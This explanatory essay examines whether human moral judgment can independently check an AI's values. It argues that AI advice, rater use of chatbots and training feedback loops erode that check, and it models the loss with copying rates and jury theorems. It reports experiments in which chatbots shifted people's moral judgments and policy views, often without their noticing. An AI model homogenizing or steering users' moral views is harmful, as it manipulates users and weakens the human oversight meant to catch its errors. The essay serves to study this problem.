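# Human moral judgment as an independent check on AI values

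## What it means to check an AI's values against human judgment

AI chatbots give moral advice, and the companies that build them try to shape the values behind it. One way to find mistakes in those values is to ask the AI and people the same moral questions and see where their answers differ. This comparison, called the human check, depends on the assumption that when an AI is wrong, most people will not have made the same mistake. That assumption is harder to defend once people have spent years taking advice from the AI being tested.

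Suppose a large part of a country uses the same assistant for everyday decisions, and it always advises that a person may break a promise whenever the total outcome would be slightly better. A man has promised to drive his neighbour to a hospital appointment, and then gets the chance to do someone else a slightly bigger favour that morning. The assistant tells him to break his promise. When the assistant is first released, most people find this advice wrong, because they think a promise matters in itself and a small gain does not justify breaking it. Five years later, most users agree with the assistant.

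A researcher who then compares the assistant's values with users' judgments finds close agreement. The users may have been too strict about promises until the assistant gave them sound reasons to change their minds. Or they may be repeating advice they have heard from the assistant so often that it now seems like common sense. The survey result is the same either way, so its value as evidence depends partly on how many people formed their answers for themselves.

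### How human judgment enters an AI

A value framework is the pattern of moral weights and rules that an AI's answers follow, whether its developer wrote the pattern down or the AI acquired it in training. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* is a long written framework that describes the values the company wants its Claude models to have. According to Fortune (2026), the model uses these principles during training to criticise and revise its own responses, so Anthropic does not rely on human feedback alone. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents it as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, which the company revises in response to public feedback.

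The values an AI learns can differ from those its developer wrote down. Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals. In the promise case, the AI could have learned that small gains outweigh promises without anyone at the company writing that rule, if the people who rated answers during training tended to prefer the ones that added up benefits. Checking the AI's values therefore requires examining its answers, and reading the developer's document is not enough.

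Those ratings enter training through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* Paid workers compare or rank possible answers. The developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a single number predicting how much people would like it. An algorithm then adjusts the AI so that its answers earn higher numbers. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that the judgments come from a small set of contractors, who are instructed by an even smaller set of employees, and that an outsider with enough resources could skew them through bribery or by shifting the political climate. A widely used AI could also shift that climate without anyone intending it. Ordinary users act as raters too. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human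 Feedback* (2025) gives the example of ChatGPT asking a user to pick the better of two responses, a choice that presumably helps train a later reward model.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) checks a written framework, the company's Model Spec, against human judgment. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each of a set of prompts on which reasonable people might differ. A reasoning model instructed to apply the Spec ranked the same responses, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. In response, OpenAI adopted some changes to the Spec, deferred others and rejected the rest. The two sets of rankings were not fully independent, however. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had earlier training on data about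 human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. The participants also varied in how much they used AI, and agreement from someone who has never used a chatbot is better evidence than agreement from a daily user.

### The training loop

The check weakens further when the raters consult an AI. In an early test, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers given a summarization task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, used a language model to do it. Summarizing invites such help. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) came closer to opinion research with a short survey about drones and privacy, run in summer 2025. They flagged respondents who admitted to using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. They flagged 8% of respondents to the basic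 survey on Prolific, a platform geared to academic research, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin could not confirm these suspicions, and about 40% of the Mechanical Turk respondents had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordinated activity.

Answers from suspected AI users also differed in substance. When the survey asked how drone operators should handle personal data, 11.1% of these respondents wanted it deleted, compared with 29.6% of the others. A researcher who took the suspect answers at face value would have underestimated support for deletion. The suspect answers were also more similar to one another in meaning.

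An AI can influence people's judgments even when they don't paste in its whole answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied people who reviewed an AI's suggestions and were free to reject them. Crowdworkers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, choosing from a list of themes. Only 40% of the labels GPT-4 proposed were also chosen by a majority of annotators working unaided. When other annotators saw GPT-4's proposals first, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, even when they were told that the suggestions came from an AI. These annotators also felt more confident in their answers.

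Schroeder and colleagues then used the human labels to grade GPT-4 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong and missed labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who worked unaided and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Its own labels were the same in both cases, so the whole improvement came from the change in the human labels. Schroeder and colleagues allow that experts might resist the suggestions better than crowdworkers. Annotators' attitudes toward AI also seem to matter. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who thought well of AI left more of its wrong suggestions uncorrected, even in a task with objective answers.

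These steps form a loop. An AI influences the raters, their ratings train the reward model, and the reward model shapes the next AI, which influences the next raters. In the promise case, raters who use the assistant at home come to prefer answers that tally outcomes, and the next version gives such answers more firmly. Agreement between raters and the AI rises with each version, even though nobody has reconsidered the ethics of promises. The strength of this loop at any AI company is unknown. None of these experiments measured moral judgment, and contractors under a company's supervision may behave differently from anonymous workers on Mechanical Turk.

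### Independence from the system under test

Reference judgments are the human judgments to which a researcher compares an AI's. For the check to work, they must be independent, meaning that they would not have changed to match the AI's mistakes. Suppose an assistant spends five years telling people in a country that they may break a promise when keeping it would be too burdensome, and they come to agree. If they would have agreed just as readily with the opposite view, that a promise binds almost no matter what, their agreement is no evidence about promises. If they would have rejected that view because the reasons for it were worse, they have learned something. Nobody can rerun the five years to find out which is true, so the check needs reference judgments that the assistant had no chance to shape.

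Parents, religion, schools and media shape people's moral judgment, so requiring judgment free of all influence would disqualify everyone. In this check, "uninfluenced" means only that neither the AI being tested nor any system that shares its sources has shaped the judgment. For example, a woman may hold promises sacred because her grandmother did. Even if she is wrong, the AI did not cause her mistake, so her answer can still expose an error that the AI introduced.

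The condition about shared sources is needed because different AI systems can make the same errors. In the labelling experiment, Schroeder and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with Llama, a model from another company. On the same scale from 0 to 1, the two models' agreement with each other was 0.62, while agreement with the unaided people was 0.47 for GPT-4 and 0.44 for Llama. If moral judgments follow the same pattern, people who had taken their views from Llama would make a poor check on GPT-4 even if they had never used GPT-4. Humans and AI systems also share one source that nobody can remove, the human writing from which the systems learn. If living people share a prejudice found in that writing, the check will not detect it, which is one reason for the objection that human values are themselves unreliable.

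Independence comes in degrees. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, offer a model that makes this precise. For each question a rater *i* has two possible answers: *X*ᵢ, the rater's own judgment after real effort, and *Z*ᵢ, a cheap answer from a language model. In the simplest version the rater reports

- *X*ᵢ with probability *p*ᵢ;
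- otherwise, something that carries no information about *X*ᵢ, such as the copied answer *Z*ᵢ.

If copying is the only shortcut, 1 − *p*ᵢ is the copying rate, the share of answers that repeat the AI's. To estimate what the raters add, a researcher collects the AI's answers and groups the questions on which the AI answered alike. Within each group, the researcher checks whether two raters agree more often on the same question than on two different questions. Any extra agreement on the same question reflects information the raters contributed themselves. Raters who merely copy show little or no extra agreement, because the AI's answer already accounts for how often they agree.

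This works for a worker who pastes from a chatbot. It fails in the promise case because Zhang and colleagues assume that *X*ᵢ, the rater's own judgment, is connected with the AI's answer only through the correct answer. After five years, the user's own judgment has absorbed the assistant's rule. A user who has absorbed it completely reports sincerely but scores no better than the worker who copies, because neither adds information beyond the AI's answers. The score also doesn't distinguish users who were right to change their minds from users who merely echo the assistant.

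### What agreement could be evidence of

If independent reference judgments match the AI's, what the match establishes depends on why human judgments matter. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, observes that in practice a developer can align an AI only with some set of beliefs about value, not with value itself. His discussion suggests three reasons for taking those beliefs seriously, and AI influence does different damage depending on the reason.

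**Moral truth.** People's moral beliefs may reflect facts about right and wrong. Gabriel warns that people can be mistaken, and that we can't infer what ought to be done from what they already believe. AI influence makes their beliefs weaker evidence, just as testimony is weaker when the witnesses have all read the same newspaper story. Even if the assistant is right about promises, its users' agreement is only weak support for its view.

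**What people value.** Shared ideals help a community cooperate and settle conflicts, so there is reason to align an AI with them whether or not moral facts exist. When AI influences what people value, the assistant fits the public better because the public has changed. On this reading, the survey in year five is accurate, since users really do care less about promises than they did. The worry is how they came to care less. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people who have had few opportunities may reconcile themselves to deprivation and want less, so an accurate report of what people want now can be a poor guide to what they are entitled to.

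**Acceptance.** Gabriel puts most weight on whether people with different moral outlooks can endorse the principles that govern an AI, because otherwise some people impose their values on the rest. Klingefjord and colleagues similarly require that the people a model affects should recognize and endorse its values. An AI's influence on people undermines their consent, because a system cannot gain authority from an endorsement it produced. Later endorsements can still have value. Following the philosopher John Rawls, Gabriel wants people to keep affirming the principles after seeing them in practice, and the users in year five have seen them in practice for some time. Their agreement counts for more if they had a real opportunity to reject the principles.

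### How independence is lost and how to preserve it

An AI can make human judgment less independent through persuasion, homogenization (people's views or wording grow more alike because they draw on the same few systems) and epistemic dependence (people rely on an AI so much that they stop forming judgments without it, or become less able to). In its constitution, Anthropic wants Claude to be wary of versions of all three: nudging people towards its own views, "excessive dependence on AI" and "a homogenization of views". There are three ways to preserve reference judgments, which are to keep some populations apart from AI, measure people's views before an AI is deployed, or turn to records of past moral judgments. For the promise case, that means finding people who never used the assistant, using a survey of its future users taken before its release, or reading what earlier generations wrote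 about keeping their word.

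## How much agreement proves when people have learned from the AI

When people repeat an AI's moral answers, their agreement is weaker evidence that the AI is right. A small probability model shows how much weaker. It covers yes-or-no moral questions that have a right answer, such as whether a man who promised his neighbour a lift may break his promise.

### A model of copying

The model rests on three assumptions:

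- The AI gives the right answer with probability 0.8.
- A person who judges alone gives the right answer with probability *h* = 0.7, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.
- With probability *c*, the copying rate, the person repeats the AI's answer, right or wrong. Otherwise she judges alone.

Copying here includes sincere answers from people who would have agreed with the AI whatever it said. The values 0.8 and 0.7 are illustrations, not estimates. Measuring how often an AI is right about morality would first require a trusted set of right answers.

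Suppose the person agrees with the AI. If the AI is right, she has either copied it (probability *c*) or judged alone and got the answer right (probability (1 − *c*)*h*). If the AI is wrong, she has either copied it or made the same mistake alone. With only two possible answers, everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer, so the second probability is (1 − *c*)(1 − *h*). Dividing the total for the first case by the total for the second gives the likelihood ratio of agreement:

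(*c* + (1 − *c*)*h*) / (*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *h*))

A ratio of 1 would mean agreement is no evidence. When nobody copies, the ratio is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Before hearing from anyone, the researcher should put the odds that the AI is right at 4 to 1 (0.8 against 0.2). One person's agreement multiplies those odds by 2.33, which raises the probability from 0.80 to 0.90. At higher copying rates, the same agreement raises it less.

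| Copying rate | Chance of agreement if the AI is right | Chance of agreement if the AI is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the AI is right, given agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2.33 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 1.31 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.04 | 0.81 |

Asking more people makes up for copying, but slowly. At a copying rate of 0.5, about three people have to agree with the AI to provide as much evidence as one person who judged alone. At 0.9, it takes about twenty.

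Copying does not change how strongly one person's disagreement counts against the AI. In this model people can disagree with the AI only when they have judged alone, so the copying rate cancels out of the likelihood ratio, which is always (1 − *h*)/*h*, or 0.43. One person's disagreement lowers the probability that the AI is right from 0.80 to 0.63, whether copying is rare or common. However, disagreement becomes rarer as copying spreads. The chance that one person flags a mistake by the AI is (1 − *c*)*h*, which falls from 0.70 with no copying to 0.35 at a copying rate of 0.5 and 0.07 at 0.9.

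Over 1,000 questions, the AI makes about 200 mistakes. Someone who never copies the AI objects to 140 of them, and also to 240 of its 800 right answers. Someone who copies it 90% of the time objects to 14 of the mistakes and 24 of the right answers. In both cases, about 37% of the objections are correct. A researcher should therefore take an objection from a heavily exposed population as seriously as any other, even though it cannot settle who is right. If such a population doesn't object, that is very weak evidence that the AI has made no mistakes.

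### When the majority endorses the mistake

Researchers usually ask many people and look at what most of them say. When the AI is wrong, each person gives the right answer only if she judges alone and judges correctly, which has probability (1 − *c*)*h*. If that is below one half, most people in a large sample will endorse the AI's mistake. Rearranging (1 − *c*)*h* < 0.5 gives the condition

*c* > (*h* − 0.5)/*h*

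For *h* = 0.7 the threshold is 0.2/0.7, or about 29%, so the majority can stop working as a check while most people are still forming their own judgments.

In a large sample, the majority's answer changes abruptly as copying increases. With 1,001 people, the majority rejects a mistaken answer from the AI about 94% of the time when the copying rate is 25%, but only about 0.2% of the time when it is 35%. The copying rate at which this change happens is lower for questions people find hard. It is 9% if people are right only 55% of the time on their own, and it stays below 50% even if they are almost never wrong on their own.

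Voting theorists have studied this arrangement for decades as the opinion leader model, in which each voter follows an outside figure with some fixed probability and otherwise votes on her own judgment. *To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to votes with more than two options and voters of unequal ability. Let Δ*p* be the margin by which unaided voters, on average, favour the right option over any rival. A large electorate is sure to find the right option, however bad the leader, only if the rate of following stays below Δ*p*/(Δ*p* + 1). With two options and *h* = 0.7, the margin is 0.4 and the limit is again 29%.

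Karge and colleagues also consider electorates with several leaders, each followed by a different group. If the leaders always make the same mistakes, the result is the same as with one leader. Therefore, if four AI assistants make the same moral mistakes, a country whose people divide their questions among them is no better protected than a country with one assistant.

Counting only which side has the majority leaves out the size of the minority, which is also informative. At a copying rate of 50%, about 85% of people agree with the AI when it is right and 65% when it is wrong. The majority sides with the AI in both cases, but a researcher who knew the copying rate could easily tell them apart. However, the model also gives 85% agreement when the AI is wrong and the copying rate is about 79%. Without a separate estimate of copying, the researcher cannot distinguish a correct AI from a mistaken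 one that more people have copied. Persuasion experiments measure how far an AI moves people in one or a few sittings, not the copying rate after years of use.

### Condorcet's theorem and common causes

The case for trusting large numbers of people goes back to the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form. If a group votes on a question with two possible answers, and each member is right with the same probability, above one half, independently of the others, then the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows. When each member has a 70% chance of being right, a majority of three people is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%.

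People's judgments can fail to be independent even if they never talk to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists common causes that affect many voters at once, including shared evidence, shared concepts and even noise or heat in the room. If one voter gets the answer wrong, the common cause was probably misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) notes that this correlation can reduce or even reverse the advantage of larger groups, although crowds still outperform individuals when the correlation stays below certain limits.

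One repair is to treat the common causes as fixed. Among voters who all heard the same witness, the remaining differences between votes may well be independent. But the witness may be lying, in which case each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, and a larger jury is more likely to convict the wrong person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of the theorem that allows for this. As the group grows, its chance of being right approaches the probability that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither answer. That limit is below 1 whenever the circumstances can mislead.

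A widely used AI is a common cause of this kind. Once the copying rate in the model passes 29%, the majority of a very large group gives the same answer as the AI, so it is right 80% of the time. At a copying rate of 50%, a group of eleven does slightly better, at about 83%, because a small group sometimes has enough people who judged alone to outvote the copiers, which almost never happens in a very large group.

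People may have good reason to copy. In the model, copying half the time raises a person's accuracy from 70% to 75%, and always copying raises it to 80%. Cato and Inoue (2022), in *Are good leaders truly good?*, consider voters who know how reliable an opinion leader is and follow whichever is more accurate, the leader or their own judgment. If the leader is more accurate, they all follow, so the majority is right exactly as often as the leader, however many people vote.

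Cato and Inoue then drop the assumption of perfect rationality and assume only that people follow better leaders more often. For example, voters might be right 55% of the time on their own. One leader is right 80% of the time and voters follow him 20% of the time, while another is right 60% of the time and voters follow him 5% of the time. Only the 5% rate is below the 9% threshold, so a large electorate reliably finds the truth under the worse leader but not under the better one. Cato and Inoue assume this link between quality and influence and do not measure it. If it holds for AI, a survey is least able to find the mistakes of an assistant that people trust because it is usually right, even though each user is better off copying it.

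Condorcet's theorem requires voters to be independent of one another, but people checking an AI's values need to be independent of the AI. A thousand people raised in one strict religious community may share a mistaken view of promises, and then they are hardly better than a single voter at finding the truth. They can still expose a mistake that the AI introduced, because their view did not come from it. A thousand people from different backgrounds who all use the same assistant may look like a better jury but be worse at catching its mistakes, because they may have learned the same mistakes from it.

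Very high agreement can be a sign that people's judgments are not independent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates how often independent advisers should disagree. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will be on each side about 61% of the time. If a real panel splits much less often than expected from its members' accuracy, its members may not be independent. Sasahara and colleagues caution that easy questions and unequal ability also reduce splits, so a researcher has to rule these out first. Ruling out easiness is hard for moral questions, because researchers usually infer that a question is easy from people's agreement on it.

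### Counting independent opinions

Statisticians can express the loss from correlation as an effective number of independent opinions. If *n* people answer and *r* is the average correlation between their answers, the effective number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula gives the effective number of people, which is how many independent people it would take for their average answer to vary by chance as much as the actual group's average. At a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 people count as about 10, and so do a million, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*.

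*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied this kind of calculation to a panel of nine language models acting as judges. Their average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. A researcher who treated unanimity as near-proof would have accepted the wrong answer on those 51 items.

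Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, connects this measure to copying by deriving the correlation that an opinion leader produces. When the leader and the voters are equally reliable, the correlation between two voters is simply the square of the copying rate. When their reliability differs, it is

*r* = *c*²*a*(1 − *a*) / (*m*(1 − *m*))

where *a* is the leader's chance of being right and *m* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h* is the chance that a voter is right after any copying. With *a* = 0.8 and *h* = 0.7, a copying rate of only 10% reduces 1,000 people to the equivalent of about 114. At 35% they count as about 10, and at 50% as fewer than 5.

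Even these figures overstate how well human judgment checks the AI. Ten people who judge independently will reject a mistaken answer from the AI by an outright majority about 85% of the time. The formula counts a thousand people who copy the AI 35% of the time as ten independent judges, yet their majority almost never rejects the mistake. The formula measures how much the group's average varies by chance across all questions, so it doesn't account for the group's errors falling on the same questions as the AI's, where the check is needed.

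### Incorporation bias in medical testing

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they evaluate a diagnostic test. They compare its results with a reference standard, the best available way to tell who is ill. If the test's own result helps to determine that standard, the comparison suffers from incorporation bias. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives the example of a study of whether a hand X-ray can predict which finger fractures will need surgery. The reference standard is whether the patient had surgery. But surgeons look at the X-ray when they decide whether to operate, so the X-ray will seem to predict the need for surgery better than it does.

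According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, the bias often arises when the reference standard relies on clinical judgment, because clinicians commonly use the test to reach their diagnosis. The bias inflates sensitivity, the share of ill patients the test identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. It is common in some fields. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviewed 18 studies of a blood test for serious infection in newborns. In 10 of them, the test it was compared with was also part of the reference standard.

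In the human check, the AI is the test and people's judgments are the standard. If a researcher scores the AI by how often people agree with it, its score in the copying model is 62% when nobody copies, 81% at a copying rate of 0.5 and 96% at 0.9, although the AI is right 80% of the time throughout. The first score is too low because people who judge alone make mistakes. The second is close to 80% only because the effects of human error and copying happen to cancel out. The Catalogue of Bias, a reference work on errors in research, warns that incorporation can falsely lower a test's measured accuracy as well as raise it, and advises researchers who cannot avoid it to work out the likely direction of the bias.

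Medicine also has a partial remedy. *The REFER (REFer for EchocaRdiogram) protocol* describes a study of a scoring rule and a blood test for heart failure. A panel of experts first decides whether each patient has heart failure without seeing the blood test or the information the rule uses. The experts then see the rule's information and say whether it affects their view. A researcher checking an AI can likewise collect people's answers before showing them the AI's. That would have prevented the problem in Schroeder and colleagues' labelling experiment, where GPT-4's score rose because annotators had seen its suggestions. It doesn't help with users who absorbed the assistant's advice long before the survey.

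### Where the assumptions fail

A single copying rate hides differences between topics. Suppose people never copy the AI on half of all moral topics and copy it 90% of the time on the other half. The average rate is 45%, well above the threshold, yet a large majority will catch almost every AI mistake in the first half and almost none in the second. People may copy most on unfamiliar questions, where they have no settled view. If three quarters of the AI's mistakes are also on the topics where people copy, the average person catches about 23% of all its mistakes, compared with 39% if the mistakes were spread evenly. A researcher who tests the check on familiar questions about lying and theft could easily overestimate how well it works elsewhere.

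People may also copy selectively, which helps the check. Suppose that, after hearing the AI's reasons, they adopt its answer 60% of the time when it is right but only 20% of the time when it is wrong. The likelihood ratio of agreement is then 2.0, not far below the 2.33 for people who never copy, and one person catches 56% of the AI's mistakes. Alvin Goldman argues that a novice should not simply count how many experts hold each view. *When experts disagree* (2006) argues that a principle behind his argument, which it calls the non-independence principle, is not true in general. The figures for selective copying show one way in which agreement from people who are not independent can still be good evidence. But those people must be able to tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, and the researcher cannot take that ability for granted after years of exposure to the AI.

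The model also assumes that people who judge alone make mistakes unrelated to the AI's. This is doubtful for an AI trained on the writings of their own culture, and any shared mistakes make agreement weaker evidence even when nobody copies the AI.

Disagreement may not keep its full weight if some people are contrarians who reject whatever the AI says, perhaps because they dislike the company that makes it. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) includes a related group in its model of voting, "zealots" who exert an outside influence on the other voters. Suppose 5% of people always contradict the AI. When nobody else copies the AI, contrarians make little difference. One person's disagreement lowers the probability that the AI is right to 0.65, compared with 0.63 if there were no contrarians. When everyone else copies 90% of the time, sincere objections are so rare that contrarians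 account for 43% of objections to the AI's mistakes and an even larger share of objections to its right answers. Disagreement then lowers the probability only to 0.73. A researcher can reduce the problem by asking people for their reasons, or by including questions on which the AI is obviously right and seeing who still objects.

Finally, moral questions may have no right answers. Every jury theorem assumes that right answers exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this premise controversial but argues that it requires less than it seems to. A standard that a society constructed for itself before the vote is enough, so the theorems do not require moral facts that are independent of human beings.

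Even if there is no right answer, part of the model still describes how AI advice would change a survey's results. Suppose 70% of people would say, without any AI, that the man must keep his promise, and the assistant tells everyone that he may break it. At a copying rate of 0.5, only 35% of respondents will say that he must keep it, and the majority changes sides at a copying rate of 0.29, as before. The likelihood ratios no longer apply, because there is no right answer for agreement to support, but the results still misrepresent what people would have thought for themselves. If the right answer is instead set by a standard that society constructs, the researcher has to decide whether to test the AI against the standard from before its release or the one it helped to form.

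## Experiments on AI persuasion in moral matters

Psychologists can test how an AI influences moral judgment by giving different people opposite moral arguments from an AI and comparing their judgments afterwards. Nobody can run this test on a whole country, because that would mean repeating the same five years with an assistant that gives the opposite advice about promises.

### Opposite advice on the trolley problem

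Within a month of ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl ran an experiment on its moral advice, reported in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023). They asked ChatGPT in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and its answers sometimes favoured the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. They kept three answers on each side and recruited 1,851 Americans, who each read one answer and then judged a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people. In the switch version, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, someone can stop it by pushing a large stranger into its path.

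Participants found the sacrifice more acceptable when the advice favoured it. In the bridge version, where most people normally refuse to push the stranger, the advice changed which answer the majority gave. The advice influenced participants about as much when they knew it came from a chatbot as when the researchers attributed the same text to a moral advisor.

Participants also underestimated how much the advice had influenced them. When Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without it, 80% said yes. But the judgments participants thought they would have made unaided followed ChatGPT's advice about as closely as their actual judgments did. Asking users what they would have thought without the assistant is therefore unlikely to recover their independent judgments.

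The analysis covers only the 767 participants who could correctly identify both the advice and its source. People who skim an answer and forget it may be less affected. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, built on this work in two studies with 1,925 participants. ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as expert advice did, but some decisions were harder to influence, particularly those based on negative emotions. An assistant may therefore have less influence on decisions about acts that people find repellent than on decisions about matters like a broken promise to a neighbour.

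### Process dissociation

Someone who refuses to push the stranger in the bridge dilemma may feel strongly that killing is wrong, or may care little about the extra lives that pushing would save. Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, separated these tendencies with a method called process dissociation. It gives each person one score for deontological leaning, the tendency to reject harmful acts whatever they achieve, and another for utilitarian leaning, the tendency to choose whatever has the best results.

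The method originated in memory research. According to *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, it compares situations where two mental processes favour the same response with situations where they conflict. *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* gives an example in which townspeople are hiding from soldiers and a baby is about to cry. In the conflict version, the soldiers will kill everyone if they hear the baby, so smothering it has the better outcome but breaks the rule against killing. In the aligned version, the soldiers will only force the townspeople to do hard labour, so rules and outcomes both favour sparing the baby.

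Let *A* be the share of aligned dilemmas in which a person rejects the harm, and *K* the share of conflict dilemmas in which she rejects it. The method assumes that concern for outcomes settles her answer with probability *U*. When it doesn't, aversion to harm settles it with probability *D*. When neither does, she accepts the harm. This gives

- *A* = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*
- *K* = (1 − *U*)*D*

and therefore *U* = *A* − *K* and *D* = *K*/(1 − *U*).

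Suppose two people each reject the harm in 5 of 10 conflict dilemmas. A questionnaire with only conflict dilemmas would give them the same score. But one of them also rejects the harm in all 10 aligned dilemmas, which gives her a *U* of 0.5 and a *D* of 1. She cares a great deal about both rules and outcomes. The other rejects it in only 6 aligned dilemmas, which gives him a *U* of 0.1 and a *D* of about 0.56, so he cares less about both.

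Conway and Gawronski found that giving people an extra mental burden lowered only the outcome-based score, while increasing their empathy raised only the rule-based one. Neither score proves that someone holds a moral theory. *Social class and moral judgment* recommends describing the scores as tendencies to reject harm and to maximize outcomes, because people's decisions can fit a principle without resulting from it.

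### A rules bot and an outcomes bot

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used process dissociation to measure how two chatbots influenced people's moral judgments. Both were built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but one argued from moral rules and the other from consequences. In Study 1, 124 people first answered 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed every dilemma with a randomly assigned bot, in about 49 exchanges per person, and gave their own verdict after each discussion. Two weeks later, they answered the same dilemmas again without a bot.

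The table shows the average scores. They are on a standardized scale, so only the differences between them matter.

| Group | Leaning | Before | After discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules bot | Rule-based | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rules bot | Outcome-based | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcomes bot | Rule-based | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcomes bot | Outcome-based | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

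Lyu and colleagues express the gap between the groups as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Immediately after the discussions, *d* was 0.90 for rule-based leaning and 0.98 for outcome-based leaning. Two weeks later, the figures were 0.53 and 0.73. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.90 means that a randomly chosen person from the rules-bot group has a stronger rule-based leaning than one from the other group about 74% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Two weeks later, this had fallen to about 65%. These figures measure how far scores moved, so they are not copying rates.

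Each bot strengthened the leaning it argued for by almost the same amount, 0.83 for the rules bot and 0.84 for the outcomes bot. People were randomly assigned to a bot, so someone who became more attached to rules would probably have become more focused on outcomes with the other bot. If a researcher then used her answers to check the rules bot, her agreement would be little evidence that the bot was right.

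A more favourable reading is that each bot drew attention to something participants had neglected. In Study 1, neither bot significantly lowered the leaning it argued against, so participants may have gained a consideration without losing one. Even then, the answers a researcher collected from each group would reflect what that group's bot had emphasized.

Study 1 had no control group that answered the dilemmas three times without a bot. Both groups repeated the dilemmas, so comparing them cancels out any effect of repetition, but it cannot show how much each bot changed people's judgments compared with using no bot. The follow-up also used dilemmas that participants had already discussed, so some may have remembered their earlier verdicts. Lyu and colleagues interpret the lasting change as a sign that people had internalized the arguments. New dilemmas would have tested this better, because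 someone who has adopted a principle should apply it to cases the bot never mentioned.

### From dilemmas to policies

Study 2 added a control group. The 274 American participants discussed the dilemmas with the rules bot or the outcomes bot, or answered them alone. Compared with people who answered alone, the rules-bot group had a stronger rule-based leaning (*d* = 0.77) and a weaker outcome-based leaning (*d* = −0.75). The outcomes-bot group had a stronger outcome-based leaning (*d* = 0.67) and about the same rule-based leaning. Both bots had an immediate effect, but Study 2 had no follow-up, so neither study measured lasting change against an untreated group.

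Participants then considered 11 proposed policies that the bots had not discussed, including legal euthanasia, mandatory vaccination and the torture of terrorists. They rated how much they agreed with each policy and how likely they were to vote for it, on scales from 1 to 7. Lyu and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much the bots affected these ratings by changing people's moral leanings. This method multiplies the bot's effect on a leaning by the strength of the link between that leaning and the policy ratings.

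The rules bot strengthened rule-based leaning, which lowered agreement with 10 of the 11 policies (all but the death penalty) and the intention to vote for each of the 11. The largest effect on agreement was about half a point, for a policy guaranteeing free choice on abortion. The outcomes bot did not significantly change support for any policy by strengthening outcome-based leaning.

Lyu and colleagues had expected this difference. People who care about outcomes can disagree about what a policy will do, so stronger concern for outcomes may lead some to support it and others to oppose it. A researcher who measured only opinions about public issues could therefore miss the outcomes bot's effect on how people weighed moral considerations.

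The rules bot reduced support for policies that share no obvious moral rule or political direction, including abortion freedom, firearm restrictions and torture. To explain this, Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with a stronger rule-based leaning worry more about doing wrong than about failing to do good. The survey presented every policy as new, so voting against it was the safe choice.

The rules bot may also have encouraged inaction more than respect for rules. In the dilemmas, the rule-based answer is always to reject the proposed harm, so someone who dislikes intervening at all can get a high rule-based score. In *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*, Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues developed a model that treats a general preference for inaction as a separate factor. Measuring the rules bot's effect with that model would help decide between the two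 explanations.

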